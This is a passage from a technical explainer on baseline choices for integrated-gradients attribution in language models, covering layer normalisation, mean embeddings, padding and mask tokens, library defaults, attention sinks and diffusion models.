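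The gradient follows a simple rule in the flat part of the path. Let G be the model's output as a function of the sums y, before normalisation. Since scaling doesn't change the output,

G(αy) = G(y)

Differentiating both sides with respect to y gives

α∇G(αy) = ∇G(y), so ∇G(αy) = ∇G(y)/α

At half the size, the gradient is twice as large, because the same small change is twice as big relative to the vector. Putting this into the sum with m steps gives

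IGᵢ ≈ yᵢ × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ (m/k) × ∂G(y)/∂yᵢ = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) × yᵢ × ∂G(y)/∂yᵢ

The last two factors are gradient times input. Integrated gradients therefore multiplies every gradient-times-input score by the same constant, which is about 5.19 for 100 steps and 7.49 for 1,000. Both methods rank the individual scores identically. With one step, the constant is 1 and the two methods give the same scores.

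The pair (3α, α) is too small to show this, because its normalised values don't respond to small changes at all. The four-number example does. If F is again the first normalised number, the scores for the sum (7, 1, −1, −7) are:

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.364 | −0.064 | 0.036 | −0.336 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 1.888 | −0.332 | 0.187 | −1.743 | 0 |

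F rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.4 at the input, so the attributions should add up to 1.4. They add up to 0 because the entire rise happens before the first sampled point, and F is flat along the rest of the path. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps makes the individual scores larger but leaves the total at 0. Completeness still holds for the exact integral, so the completeness check shows that the approximation has failed.

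Two papers prove versions of this result. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that the total gradient-times-input score shrinks by the following factor when it passes back through layer normalisation:

1 − Var/(ε + Var)

Var is the variance of the numbers being normalised. When ε is much smaller than Var, almost nothing is left. *LibraGrad* (2024) proves that, for any fixed number of steps, the total attribution from integrated gradients with a zero baseline also approaches zero as ε approaches zero.

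The number of steps needed depends on ε and the size of the vector, so the failure can be severe in one model and mild in a similar one. Suppose the sum has 768 numbers, a norm of 1.2 and an average near zero, so its standard deviation is about 0.043. With ε = 10⁻¹², most of the change happens in roughly the first 0.002% of the path, and putting a single point there would take more than 40,000 evenly spaced steps. RoBERTa, a later model with much the same design, usually has ε = 10⁻⁵. For a vector of the same size, the steep part then covers about 7% of the path, and 100 steps would put seven points in it.

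The two methods' rankings reliably match only for the scores of individual numbers in a token's embedding, or for token scores computed from the absolute values or norms of those scores. Users normally add up the scores for all the numbers in the embedding, and under this kind of scaling each token's total is close to zero with both methods. In the BERT example, the factor from Ali and colleagues is about one part in two billion, far below the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so a ranking of these totals could mostly reflect rounding.

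Ali and colleagues propose treating the divisor s as a constant when computing gradients, so the scores no longer cancel. They developed this for gradient times input. With this change, integrated gradients would no longer guarantee completeness, because the modified gradients are not the true gradients of F.

This derivation may be relevant to a puzzling result from Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021). In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, they planted artificial clue words in texts and found that, for BERT, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline identified the words with equal precision in all nine test settings. Attributions that differ only by a constant factor would produce this match, but it could have another cause.

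Two details of the experiment don't fit well with normalisation as the explanation. First, Bastings and colleagues describe the vectors they scaled as token embeddings and don't mention position embeddings. If they scaled only the word embeddings, the constant-factor result doesn't apply. Second, they added up the signed scores within each token. If they scaled the whole sum of embeddings, these totals would have been near zero, and rounding errors would be unlikely to make the two methods match in nine settings. The two methods did differ for their LSTM, whose description includes no input normalisation. That is consistent with normalisation playing a part, but an LSTM differs from BERT in many other ways.

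### Models that normalise inside each block

A transformer processes its input in a series of blocks. BERT normalises the embeddings before the first block, so everything after that point receives the same vectors whatever the scale of the input. Many later transformers, including most recent generative models, skip this step and normalise inside each block instead. In simplified form, a block then computes

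x + A(LN(x))

Here A is attention or another learned operation. Scaling x to αx scales the first term by α but leaves the second almost unchanged, because the normalisation cancels α. The balance between the two terms therefore changes along the path, as the balance between word and position did in the middle column of the table.

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) gives the derivative for a design that normalises both before and after attention. This is the identity matrix, which comes from carrying x forward, plus a term for the normalised branch. Normalisation makes the branch's sensitivity to αx grow as 1/α, but the identity matrix stays the same. The whole gradient therefore doesn't follow the 1/α rule, and integrated gradients is no longer just a multiple of gradient times input.

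Part of the problem remains, though, because the branch in the first block can still receive the words at nearly full strength when α is 0.01, then lose them abruptly as α approaches 0. Evenly spaced steps could miss that last change, so the completeness check matters here too. Finer steps would fix this numerical error. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also objects that models trained to predict the next token never learned to treat zeros as missing information, and finer steps wouldn't change that.

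### The average embedding

The mean-embedding baseline replaces zeros with the centre of the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens with embeddings e₁ to e_V, the usual version is

ē = (1/V) × Σᵥ eᵥ

The user puts the average embedding ē at every position. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* averaged all of RoBERTa's input embeddings for its baseline, but kept the original embeddings of the markers and the padding.

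An average embedding that weights every token equally is mostly an average of rare tokens. In a vocabulary of 30,000, the 100 most common words get a third of one percent of the weight, although they make up about half of ordinary English text. BERT's vocabulary also contains nearly a thousand unused entries, and each gets as much weight as "the" unless the user leaves them out.

The alternative is to weight each token by its frequency, which gives the average embedding of a token in real text. This can differ greatly from the equal-weight average. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for a token that makes up half of all text and 0 for the other 999 tokens in the vocabulary. The average for that coordinate is 0.001 with equal weights and 0.5 with frequency weights.

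Real embeddings have something like this coordinate. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found a single direction in GPT-2's output embedding space along which a word's position correlates well with its frequency. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for its input, so an equal-weight average should lie towards the rare end of this direction, and a frequency-weighted average closer to the common end.

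Li and colleagues cite evidence that the embeddings of language models occupy a narrow cone, so they share a direction that averaging doesn't cancel. The mean-embedding baseline should therefore differ from the zero baseline. If 30,000 embeddings of length 1.4 pointed in random directions instead, they would nearly cancel, and their average would have a length of about 0.008, making the two baselines almost identical.

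An average that is clearly different from zero also avoids the scaling problem. The path from ē to a word's embedding usually changes direction as well as length, so layer normalisation doesn't hide the change.

The average is closer to the tokens than zero is, at least in terms of squared distance:

average of ‖eᵥ − ē‖² = average of ‖eᵥ‖² − ‖ē‖²

For example, if every token had a norm of 1.4 and the average embedding ē had a norm of 0.8, a typical token would be 1.4 from the zero vector and about 1.15 from ē. The average is closer but still not close, much as the centre of a ring is the average of the points on it but is not near any of them. Li and colleagues found that BERT's rare words are widely scattered, and suggest that this leaves "holes" between them where a vector has no well-defined meaning. They were discussing averages of vectors from BERT's later layers, but an average of input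 embeddings could land in a hole too.

The average embedding also doesn't produce the model's average output. Suppose a vocabulary has two words, "superb" and "awful", with embeddings 2 and −2, and a model detects whether a one-word review expresses a strong opinion. It scores both words 1 and scores an embedding of 0 as 0. The average output is 1, but the output at the average embedding is 0. The two are guaranteed to match only if the model is linear, and language models are not. So a user who wants the average prediction as the neutral output can't get it by averaging embeddings.

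The output can also change with the length of the text, even though the vector at each position is the same. The RoBERTa study used a model that scores how goal-directed a text is, and looked for a baseline that scored near zero. On long texts, the mean-embedding baseline scored highest of the four tested.

A "uniform" baseline can mean either this equal-weight average or tokens drawn uniformly at random, which causes some confusion. The average is the expected embedding of such a random token, but it belongs to no token itself, and the baseline repeats it at every position. A random baseline uses real tokens, usually in a meaningless order, and changes with each draw.

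Average-embedding and random-token baselines can also give different attributions. In the two-word example, the average embedding gives "superb" an attribution of 1, because the score rises from 0 to 1. A random token gives it an attribution of 0 on every draw, because the score is 1 whether the draw is "superb" or "awful". The average embedding compares "superb" with a vector the model never saw in training, while the random token compares it with words that could have been there instead.

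## Do padding, mask and unknown-word tokens stand for missing text?

Users can build a baseline by repeating a token from the model's vocabulary instead of computing a vector. Padding fills short texts up to a common length, the mask token marks a word that the model must predict, and the unknown-word token replaces text that the vocabulary can't represent. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) describes padding as the usual choice. How well each token represents missing text depends on how training shaped its embedding and how the rest of the model processes it.

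### Padding

Software processes several texts at once by arranging them in a table with rows of equal length, so it fills out shorter texts with padding tokens. BERT also receives an attention mask, a list with a 1 for each position the model can attend to and a 0 for each padding position. The attention mask is unrelated to the mask token.

Training does not update padding's input embedding, because real tokens do not attend to padding and BERT is not trained to predict anything at those positions. Enguehard calls padding untrained and writes its embedding as a vector of zeros, but *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* suggests that training may have updated it.

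Training can change the padding embedding in another way. BERT looks up input tokens in its embedding table, and during pre-training it also compares its prediction for each hidden word with every token embedding in that table. Padding is never the right answer, so training pushes its embedding away from the predictions. RoBERTa uses its table in the same two ways. In the released English BERT model, the padding embedding is not a vector of zeros.

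Training makes the model unlikely to predict padding for a hidden word, but it doesn't teach the model that a padded position is empty. Fine-tuning the model as a classifier doesn't teach it this either, because the classifier no longer scores candidate words, and the padding embedding gets no gradient as long as the attention mask hides the padding.

Padding works differently in models that don't mask it. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for text classification on the IMDB dataset*, an example for the explanation library Alibi, trains a convolutional network on film reviews with a fixed length of 100 words, padding the shorter ones. The padding isn't masked, so training updates its embedding and the network learns how to treat stretches without words. This makes a review consisting entirely of padding a much more natural baseline here than in BERT, though padding may still carry information.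 If short reviews were more often positive, for example, the network could learn to treat padding as a sign of a positive review.

### The mask token

BERT's pre-training selects 15% of the tokens in a text and replaces 80% of those with the mask token, so masks fill about 12% of the positions. BERT is trained to predict the original words. Unlike padding, the mask token gets plenty of training as an input.

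Enguehard argues that the mask should be about equally close to all words because of how it is trained. Enguehard also acknowledges the objection that a baseline should be uninformative, while the mask is a trained token.

Training doesn't necessarily make a token informative about the task, because a model can learn that the token means "unknown", which is roughly what a baseline needs. But the model learns something more specific in pre-training, which leads to four difficulties.

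- **Distance:** Pre-training rewards good guesses. It doesn't reward placing the mask embedding equally far from all words, and the later layers can make good guesses wherever it lies.
- **Presence:** A mask indicates that there is a word at its position. In "The plot is not good", masking "not" leaves a gap that BERT might fill with "very" or "really". The comparison is then between "not" and some likely word, rather than between "not" and no word.
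- **Context:** In pre-training, most of the text around a mask is intact. The usual mask baseline replaces every word, so the model has nothing to base a guess on.
- **Fine-tuning:** A sentiment classifier normally sees no masks during fine-tuning. The mask embedding stays as pre-training left it, while the layers that process it change.

Enguehard's method, Sequential Integrated Gradients, avoids the problem of missing context. It explains one word at a time, using a baseline identical to the input except for a mask in that word's place. Such a baseline is much closer to BERT's pre-training inputs.

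Each baseline differs from the input by only one word, so subtracting the model's output for the baseline from its output for the input gives that word's total attribution without any gradients. Enguehard then divides these totals by their norm, which doesn't change their ranking.

Masking one word at a time can also miss words whose effects are redundant. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word alone is enough for a classifier to give the positive class a probability of 1. Masking either one leaves the output unchanged, so both get a score of zero. An all-mask baseline removes both words together, so integrated gradients can divide the attribution between them.

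### The unknown-word token

The meaning of the unknown-word token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer that uses only whole words substitutes this token for every word outside its list. The Alibi example has a list of 10,000 words, and a 100-word extract from one of its reviews contains three unknown words. In that model the token means "a rare word", and it can become associated with the kinds of words that are often rare, such as actors' names.

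BERT splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces and uses the unknown-word token mainly for characters missing from its vocabulary, such as some emoji, so the token is rare in its training text. RoBERTa's tokenizer can build any text out of bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so it practically never uses the token. A baseline of unknown-word tokens could therefore be a row of rare words in BERT but a row of almost untrained vectors in RoBERTa.

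Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models* builds a baseline by replacing ordinary tokens with padding and keeping all special tokens, including the unknown-word token. In one of its reviews, the adjective after "quite" in a comment on an actor's performance is outside the word list, so the unknown-word token replaces it. That token is the same in the input and the baseline, so it gets zero attribution. The classifier still reads it, though, and could have learned something from the words it replaced in training. To find out, the user would have to replace the unknown-word tokens in the baseline too.

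### How neutral are rows of masks and padding?

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* bases its preference for the mask on a model's output for texts made up of only masks or only padding.

| Sequence length | Output for padding | Output for masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.07 |

With 25 tokens or more, the output is close to zero for masks but not for padding. With a single token, both outputs are far from zero and almost the same. So the mask token isn't neutral by itself in this model, and the same type of baseline can be neutral for a long review but not for a two-word one.

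It is hard to interpret "close to zero" here because the paper doesn't specify which model, task or output produced these numbers. It tests BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on sentiment classification, and BERT on question answering. The numbers can't be probabilities, since some are above 1.

If the numbers are differences between the logits for two classes, the 50-token row corresponds to probabilities of 0.52 for masks and 0.67 for padding, so the mask baseline would give a nearly neutral prediction. But if each number is the logit of one class, it doesn't determine the prediction on its own. With a logit of 0.08 for "positive", the probability of "positive" is 0.5 if the logit for "negative" is also 0.08, and 0.98 if it is −4.

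The paper also doesn't report whether these texts included the start and separator markers, or what the attention mask was. The output for padding changes considerably with length, which suggests that the mask didn't exclude the padding. If it had, adding more padding should have made little difference.

Even with these details, one set of outputs would describe only one model. Fine-tuning the same BERT on another dataset could change the output for either baseline. The measurement takes little compute, though, so users can repeat it on their own model at the length of the text they want to explain. It shows how much output the attributions have to account for, but not whether they rank the words correctly.

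### Building the baseline

In Captum's BERT tutorial, a model takes the question "What is important to us?" and a one-sentence passage, then gives each token two scores, one as the possible start of the answer and one as its possible end. The input has 26 tokens: a start marker, 6 tokens for the question, a separator, 17 tokens for the passage and a final separator.

The tutorial replaces the 23 ordinary tokens of the question and passage with padding and keeps the three markers. For a mask baseline, the user would put the mask token in the same 23 places. Either baseline has the same length as the input, as integrated gradients requires.

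The markers stay in the baseline because the model depends on them to process the text. BERT classifiers usually base their prediction on the final vector of the start marker, and the separator shows where the question ends and the passage begins. Without them, the baseline would lack both the words and the normal format of an input, and the attributions would mix the two effects. For the same reason, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* keeps the separator when it removes words to test its explanations of answers.

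The tutorial explains the highest start score anywhere in the text. For the real input, the word "to" has that score, but for the baseline it could be another position, even a marker. The attributions then explain why the highest score rose, which isn't quite the same as why the model chose "to". To explain that choice, the user should use the score at the position of "to" at both ends of the path.

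The baseline and the input should share one attention mask. If the padding were masked only in the baseline, the two ends of the path would be inputs to different functions. The tutorial sets the mask to 1 at all 26 positions for both, so the model attends to the padding, which it couldn't do during training.

Write F(x; a) for the output with embeddings x and attention mask a. Integrated gradients changes x gradually, but it can't do the same with a, which consists of zeros and ones. If the mask a belongs to the input and a′ to the baseline, a path that keeps a throughout gives attributions that add up to

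F(x; a) − F(x′; a)

The user who hides the padding in the baseline expects them to add up to

F(x; a) − F(x′; a′)

Suppose the output is 3.0 for the input, 0.7 for visible padding and 0.3 for hidden padding. The attributions add up to 3.0 − 0.7 = 2.3, but the user expects 3.0 − 0.3 = 2.7. More integration steps can't close this gap of 0.4, because it comes from switching the attention mask and not from error in approximating the integral.

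Captum can produce this mismatch if the user passes the attention mask as one of the inputs and gives it a separate baseline. In that case, Captum uses the input's mask along the whole path but the baseline's mask in the completeness check. Passing the mask as an additional argument avoids the problem because Captum then uses the same mask throughout.

Seldon's example also passes a single attention mask and pads every text to 256 tokens. "I love you, I like you" has seven ordinary tokens and two markers, followed by 247 padding tokens that the mask hides. The baseline replaces the seven ordinary tokens with padding too, but the mask leaves those seven visible. The comparison is still consistent, since the mask doesn't change along the path.

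The attributions depend on how the baseline treats positions. In the tutorial's first calculation, every token keeps its position, so the attributions measure what the words contributed given their positions. The path also starts after BERT has added the position and segment embeddings and normalised the sum, which avoids the zero baseline's scaling problem.

A second calculation gives words, positions and segments separate attributions. Its baseline assigns position 0 to all 26 tokens. Position 0 is where the start marker always goes, so this baseline puts every token in the first position rather than giving them no position. A comment in the code mentions shuffling the positions as an alternative, which would disturb the word order but still use each position once, as in a normal text.

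In this calculation, the last word of the answer, "kinds", gets a position score of 0.85 and a word score of 0.49 for the end of the answer. The tutorial divides each set of scores by its own norm, so the higher position score doesn't mean that the word's position mattered more than its meaning.

With RoBERTa, a padding baseline can also change the position numbers unintentionally, because the model's usual software numbers positions automatically and skips padding. In a ten-token text with a marker at each end, the closing marker is the twelfth token. If padding replaces the ten tokens, the software numbers the closing marker as if it were the second token and gives all the padding one reserved position. Passing the original position numbers explicitly prevents this, as does using the mask token, which the software counts like any other.

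### Token number 0 is not a zero vector

Models store their vocabulary as a numbered list, so software can represent a text as token numbers or as embeddings. A baseline of 0 is a vector of zeros if the software uses embeddings, but if it uses token numbers, 0 stands for whichever token comes first in the vocabulary, and the model looks up that token's embedding as usual.

| Model | Token number 0 |
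|---|---|
| BERT | padding |
| RoBERTa | start marker |
| Llama 2 | unknown-word token |
| GPT-2 | exclamation mark |

The same program with a baseline of 0 could therefore compare a text with padding in BERT and with a row of exclamation marks in GPT-2. Captum's *Utilities* describes 0 as a common number for the unknown-word token, which is right for Llama 2 but not for the other three. Seldon warns users to check which token the number stands for.

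It is easy to confuse token number 0 with a zero vector, as happened in an exchange about Inseq, a library for explaining text generators. When the user JanAthmer asked how to set the baseline to 0, a maintainer replied that Inseq didn't support changing the baseline, and suggested trying a zero vector by editing the source code to use zeros in place of the unknown-word token's number. But Inseq's code uses that number to build a list of token numbers, so the edit would select token number 0 rather than a zero vector.

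### What the libraries use by default

| Software | Baseline if the user gives none | What happens to the markers |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, given embeddings | vectors of zeros | replaced |
| Captum, given token numbers | token number 0 | replaced |
| Alibi, given token numbers | token number 0 | replaced |
| Inseq | unknown-word token | end marker kept |

Captum's default baseline puts 0 at every position, so for BERT it replaces the start marker and separators with padding too. The tutorial's baseline keeps them, so two people can both use "Captum with padding" on the same model and get different attributions. Captum also has a helper that fills a baseline with a token the user chooses. It gives padding as the typical example, but the user has to supply the padding token's ID.

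Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* first explains a prompt by replacing phrases. It discusses the choice of replacements at length, and replaces "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" to keep the text natural. It then uses integrated gradients without setting a baseline, which shows how a default can go unnoticed.

By default, Inseq uses the tokenizer's unknown-word token as the baseline. If the tokenizer doesn't have one, Inseq uses the padding token, and if there is no padding token either, it uses the end-of-text token. Two models explained with the same Inseq settings may therefore have different kinds of baseline.

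The example scores for *Transformers Interpret* suggest that its baseline keeps the markers, but they don't show which token fills the other positions. Reports of attributions from any of these packages should therefore name the package, the replacement token and the markers kept. Converting the baseline's token numbers back into text before the calculation is a quick way to check the last two.

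## What can serve as a baseline in a generative model?

Most chatbots run on models that write one token at a time, predicting each from the tokens before it. Choosing a baseline for these models is harder than for BERT. Most have no mask token, because their training never hides a word in the middle of a text. GPT-2 and Llama 2 have no padding token either, and Qwen2.5 uses its end-of-text token as padding.

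Papers use different baselines. *Noiser* (2025) uses all-zero embeddings, and *AxBench* (2025) uses the embedding of a single space. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses Captum's default baseline for integrated gradients, and for a related method it sets every token ID to 0. Its models include Llama 2, where ID 0 is the unknown-word token, and Phi-2, where it is an exclamation mark, as in the GPT-2 vocabulary that Phi-2 inherits.

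The user also has to decide which tokens to replace. A prompt can contain formatting markers, instructions and a question, and once the model starts to answer, its own words become part of the input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est" if every earlier token moves from the baseline to its real value, but to "black" if the French words keep their real values along the whole path.

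Neither result is wrong, but a reader who treats the first as a measure of the prompt's influence will conclude that the prompt hardly mattered. In a test on 120 questions, the model's own words got 29% of the attribution, the question got 25%, and the rest of the input got 46%, so tokens that people rarely think about can matter a great deal.

### A path from all-zero embeddings

One advantage of a zero baseline in Llama 3.2 is that it makes every logit exactly zero, so F is zero at the baseline if F is a logit. This happens because the model's layers add no constants, so if every input embedding is zero, every later vector is zero too. The model then gives each of its roughly 128,000 tokens the same probability, which is the prediction with maximum entropy.

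The problem arises along the path from the baseline to the input. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients with this baseline to explain why Llama-3.2 1B favoured the word "liberal" in a description of a person. Their own method, which uses only the gradient at the actual input, pointed to "Columbia". Integrated gradients gave so much credit to the first few tokens that "Columbia" hardly stood out.

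They then plotted the size of the gradient at each token for several values of α. Near α = 0.01, the gradient was largest at the start of the text and fell roughly exponentially from there. At intermediate values of α, it often peaked at words such as "and". The gradients at α near zero were also large, so they dominated the average over the path.

That diagnosis rests on one prompt. Liu and colleagues ran a broader test on six models, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, one of stories whose last word depends on distant context and one of translations from German. They replaced the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. A larger drop means the method had found tokens with more influence on the prediction.

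| Model | Stories: integrated gradients | Stories: gradient times input | Translation: integrated gradients | Translation: gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

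Integrated gradients did much worse on two of the models and about equally well on both Qwen models. On Gemma-3 4B's translations, it beat every other method in the study. The poor results are surprising because the test removed tokens by setting them to zero, which should favour a method with a zero baseline.

Part of the gap could be numerical error, since the test used 20 steps, whereas *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* settled on 500 for its Llama models. *GrAInS* (2025) was more favourable to integrated gradients, finding it the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried on language and vision-language models, with a masked or zero embedding as the baseline.

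### Do attention sinks explain the early bias?

Liu and colleagues blame attention sinks. In attention, each position takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, with weights that must add up to 1. A sink is a token, usually the first, that gets a large weight regardless of its meaning, and models come to depend on it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how predictions collapse when software drops the first few tokens from a model's memory to save space, and recover when the software keeps just four of them.

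*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced how the sink forms in Llama 2 and several other models. The first attention layer marks the first token. A neuron in a later layer responds to that mark by adding very large values to the token's vector, which then attracts attention in the layers above. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measured this growth in Llama-3.2 3B, where the norm of the start marker's vector rises from 1.13 at the input to about 594 a few layers later.

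On this account, a text scaled almost to zero carries so little information that the sink dominates the model's computation. That is plausible, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it. A test would be fairly simple, because Yona and colleagues showed that switching off a few neurons shrinks the sink. If the early bias remained after that, something else would have to be causing it.

The decline in the plot has at least one other possible explanation, which doesn't require a sink. Near zero, the scores that determine the first layer's attention weights almost vanish, so each position gives nearly equal weight to itself and everything before it. Suppose two layers in a row do this with a text of four tokens, and ignore the copy of each vector that a transformer carries forward unchanged. The first token then supplies 52% of the last position's final vector, the second 27%, the third 15% and the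 fourth 6%. Earlier tokens contribute more because they reach the last position both directly and through every token in between. The shares fall by about half at each step, much like the decline in the plot.

Layer normalisation may also contribute to the large gradients near zero, because it amplifies small changes to a short vector. With Llama's ε of 10⁻⁵, it amplifies most small changes to a 3,072-dimensional embedding of norm 1.13 about six times as much at α = 0.05 as at α = 1. This happens at every position, so it could explain why the start of the path contributes so much, but not why early tokens benefit.

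Some newer models have gates that let an attention layer output nothing, which removes the reason for a sink, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*. The bias should be weaker in those models if sinks cause it, but gates may not help if equal weights cause it.

### When the path switches experts

Nguyen found a different problem with a zero baseline in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router picks a few small networks, called experts, from a larger set to process each token. As the embeddings move along the path, the router changes its picks and the output can jump. Gradients don't include these jumps, so if the output rises by 1.0 in total and 0.4 of that comes from a jump, the attributions add up to 0.6 however many steps the user takes.

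Using the experts chosen for the real input along the whole path made the gap much smaller. It also changed the comparison, because the baseline's output now came from experts that the router might not have picked for it. A better filler token wouldn't avoid this trade-off, since the router can switch experts along the path from any baseline.

### Keeping the prompt's structure

Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, used a baseline designed for chat prompts. They asked models that read both images and text to rate how concrete a word is. Their baseline keeps the chat template and all special tokens, but replaces the user's text with padding, or with end-of-text tokens if the model has no padding token. It also replaces the picture with a black image and leaves the attention mask unchanged.

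Keeping the template also gives good reason to expect less early bias, though nobody seems to have measured it. In a next-token model, the first token can't receive information from later ones, so its vectors don't depend on the rest of the prompt. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* confirmed this for Llama-3.2 3B, where the first token's vectors were identical in all eight prompts tested. If the input and the baseline share the first token, the vectors that make it a sink therefore stay constant along the whole path, whereas a path from an all-zero baseline shrinks them and builds them up again.

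Take a prompt with a system instruction, which the developer writes, and a question from the user. The probabilities are invented.

| Part of the prompt | Input | Baseline A | Baseline B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening markers | present | kept | kept |
| System instruction | "Answer with a single digit." | kept | padding |
| Markers between the turns | present | kept | kept |
| User's text | "How concrete is the word nature, from 1 to 5?" | padding | padding |
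| Markers that open the model's turn | present | kept | kept |
| Probability of "3" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Sum of the attributions | | 0.600 | 0.699 |

Baseline A keeps the instruction to give a digit but removes the question, so the attributions explain why the model chose "3" given that it had to choose a digit. With baseline B, they explain why it wrote "3" rather than whatever it would write in an empty conversation, so the words "single digit" can also receive attribution. The user's words get different attributions too when the path starts from a different baseline, so the extra 0.099 can't be attributed to the instruction alone.

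Baseline A can hide the most important part of a prompt. If the instruction were "Always answer 3", the probability would be close to 1 with or without the question. The attributions would sum to almost zero, and the instruction would get exactly zero even though it determined the answer. Replacing the instruction while keeping the question would test the instruction's effect, and replacing only "nature" would show what that word contributed.

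The markers that open the model's turn should normally stay in all of these baselines. Without them, the model might continue the user's message instead of answering it, and the attributions would mostly reflect that change.

Jiang and colleagues applied their baseline to one word, "nature", which people rate 2.92 out of 5 for concreteness. With a white image or random noise, Qwen2.5-VL answered 3, and the image received 0.2% or 4.5% of the attribution, respectively. With real photographs, it answered 5, and the image's share rose to 7.8% and 9.9%. They read this as a sign that the photographs distracted the model. But they always computed attributions for the logit of the token the model chose, so the results for the white image and noise are for "3", while those for the photographs are for "5". They also used only eight steps.

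Their path started at the first transformer block rather than at the embeddings. Attention inside that block mixes the tokens, so if the path runs between the block's outputs, a marker that comes after the user's text already differs between input and baseline. It can then get some attribution even though the marker token is the same in both. Only a path between embeddings guarantees that unchanged tokens get zero attribution.

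### Is an end-of-text token a good filler?

During training, an end-of-text token usually separates unrelated documents, so it marks a boundary between texts rather than missing text. A model also rarely sees several of these tokens in a row.

Repeating any token many times can also create attention sinks. Llama encodes positions by rotating the vectors that determine the attention weights. If the tokens are all the same, averaging them gives the same result whatever the weights, so the first attention layer produces the same output for each one. Yona and colleagues found that this layer then marks each repeated token as if it were the first, which turns them into sinks too. The effect grew with the number of repetitions, and appeared when they repeated a token hundreds of times after a normal opening. Replacing a ten-word question with padding may therefore be safe, but a baseline that replaces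 a long document with one repeated token could be full of sinks.

Models also differ in how they handle a repeated token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that GPT-2 XL keeps its attention sink at the first token even when the whole text repeats one token, because the model adds a different learned vector at each position.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared several baselines for integrated gradients on the same next-token model. Liu and colleagues came closest when they repeated their removal test, replacing the removed tokens with padding instead of zeros, but they kept the zero baseline for integrated gradients. They avoided start and end markers as replacements because these can act as sinks. In Qwen, however, padding and end-of-text are the same token, so the replacement was an end marker.

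Replacing removed tokens with padding instead of zeros changed some results substantially. For stories on Gemma-3 1B, the score for integrated gradients rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score for gradient times input fell from 1.56 to 0.80. Removing random tokens scored 0.63, so the padding version hardly separated good rankings from bad ones. On Llama-3.2 3B, the gap between the two methods remained, with scores of 0.77 and 1.32. Since the choice of filler can matter this much for a few tokens, it could also matter for a baseline, which replaces all of them, but the test doesn't show which baseline would be better.

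### Masks in diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models, which start with masks and fill them in over several steps, offer the mask as a more natural baseline. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with masks, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that this teaches the model to treat a mask as "no information at this position".

The amount of masking makes this case stronger than the one for BERT, which sees masks at only about 12% of positions. Steerling-8B, the model in that paper, draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 for each block of text, with every rate equally likely. A block of ten tokens is then entirely masked with probability

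∫₀¹ t¹⁰ dt = 1/11

Rows of masks are a normal input for this model. Later training could weaken the argument if it masks only the answers and never the prompts.

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, built a method called Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients around such a baseline. It explains how strongly the model favours its own answer at a chosen step of the generation, in four stages:

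1. Run the model on the full prompt and the partly finished answer, and record the vectors at one layer.
2. Mask the whole prompt, leave the answer as it is, and record the vectors at the same layer.
3. Move in a straight line from the second set of vectors to the first, averaging the gradients on the way.
4. Add up the attributions at each position.

The attribution scores sum to the change in the answer's log-probability when the prompt replaces the masks. This comparison covers the whole prompt, including instructions and fixed wording. When the scores are computed at a layer after the input, attention has already carried information from the prompt into the answer's positions. Some of the total can therefore be assigned to those positions, even though the answer's tokens never change. The prompt tokens' scores may then not add up to the total.

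In one hand-picked example, the model had to judge whether "channel" had the same meaning in two sentences. Most of the attribution went to the two uses of "channel" and the words around them, and almost none went to the fixed wording. One would hope for this result, but it comes from a single model with 355 million parameters, and Aswal and Hudelot didn't try another baseline. They did check the numerical accuracy thoroughly. With 1,000 integration steps, the attributions came within 0.8% of the expected total at all 72 combinations of layer and step they examined.

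### Between a mask and a word

Masked training covers both ends of the path but not the points in between, where every position holds a blend of a mask and a word.

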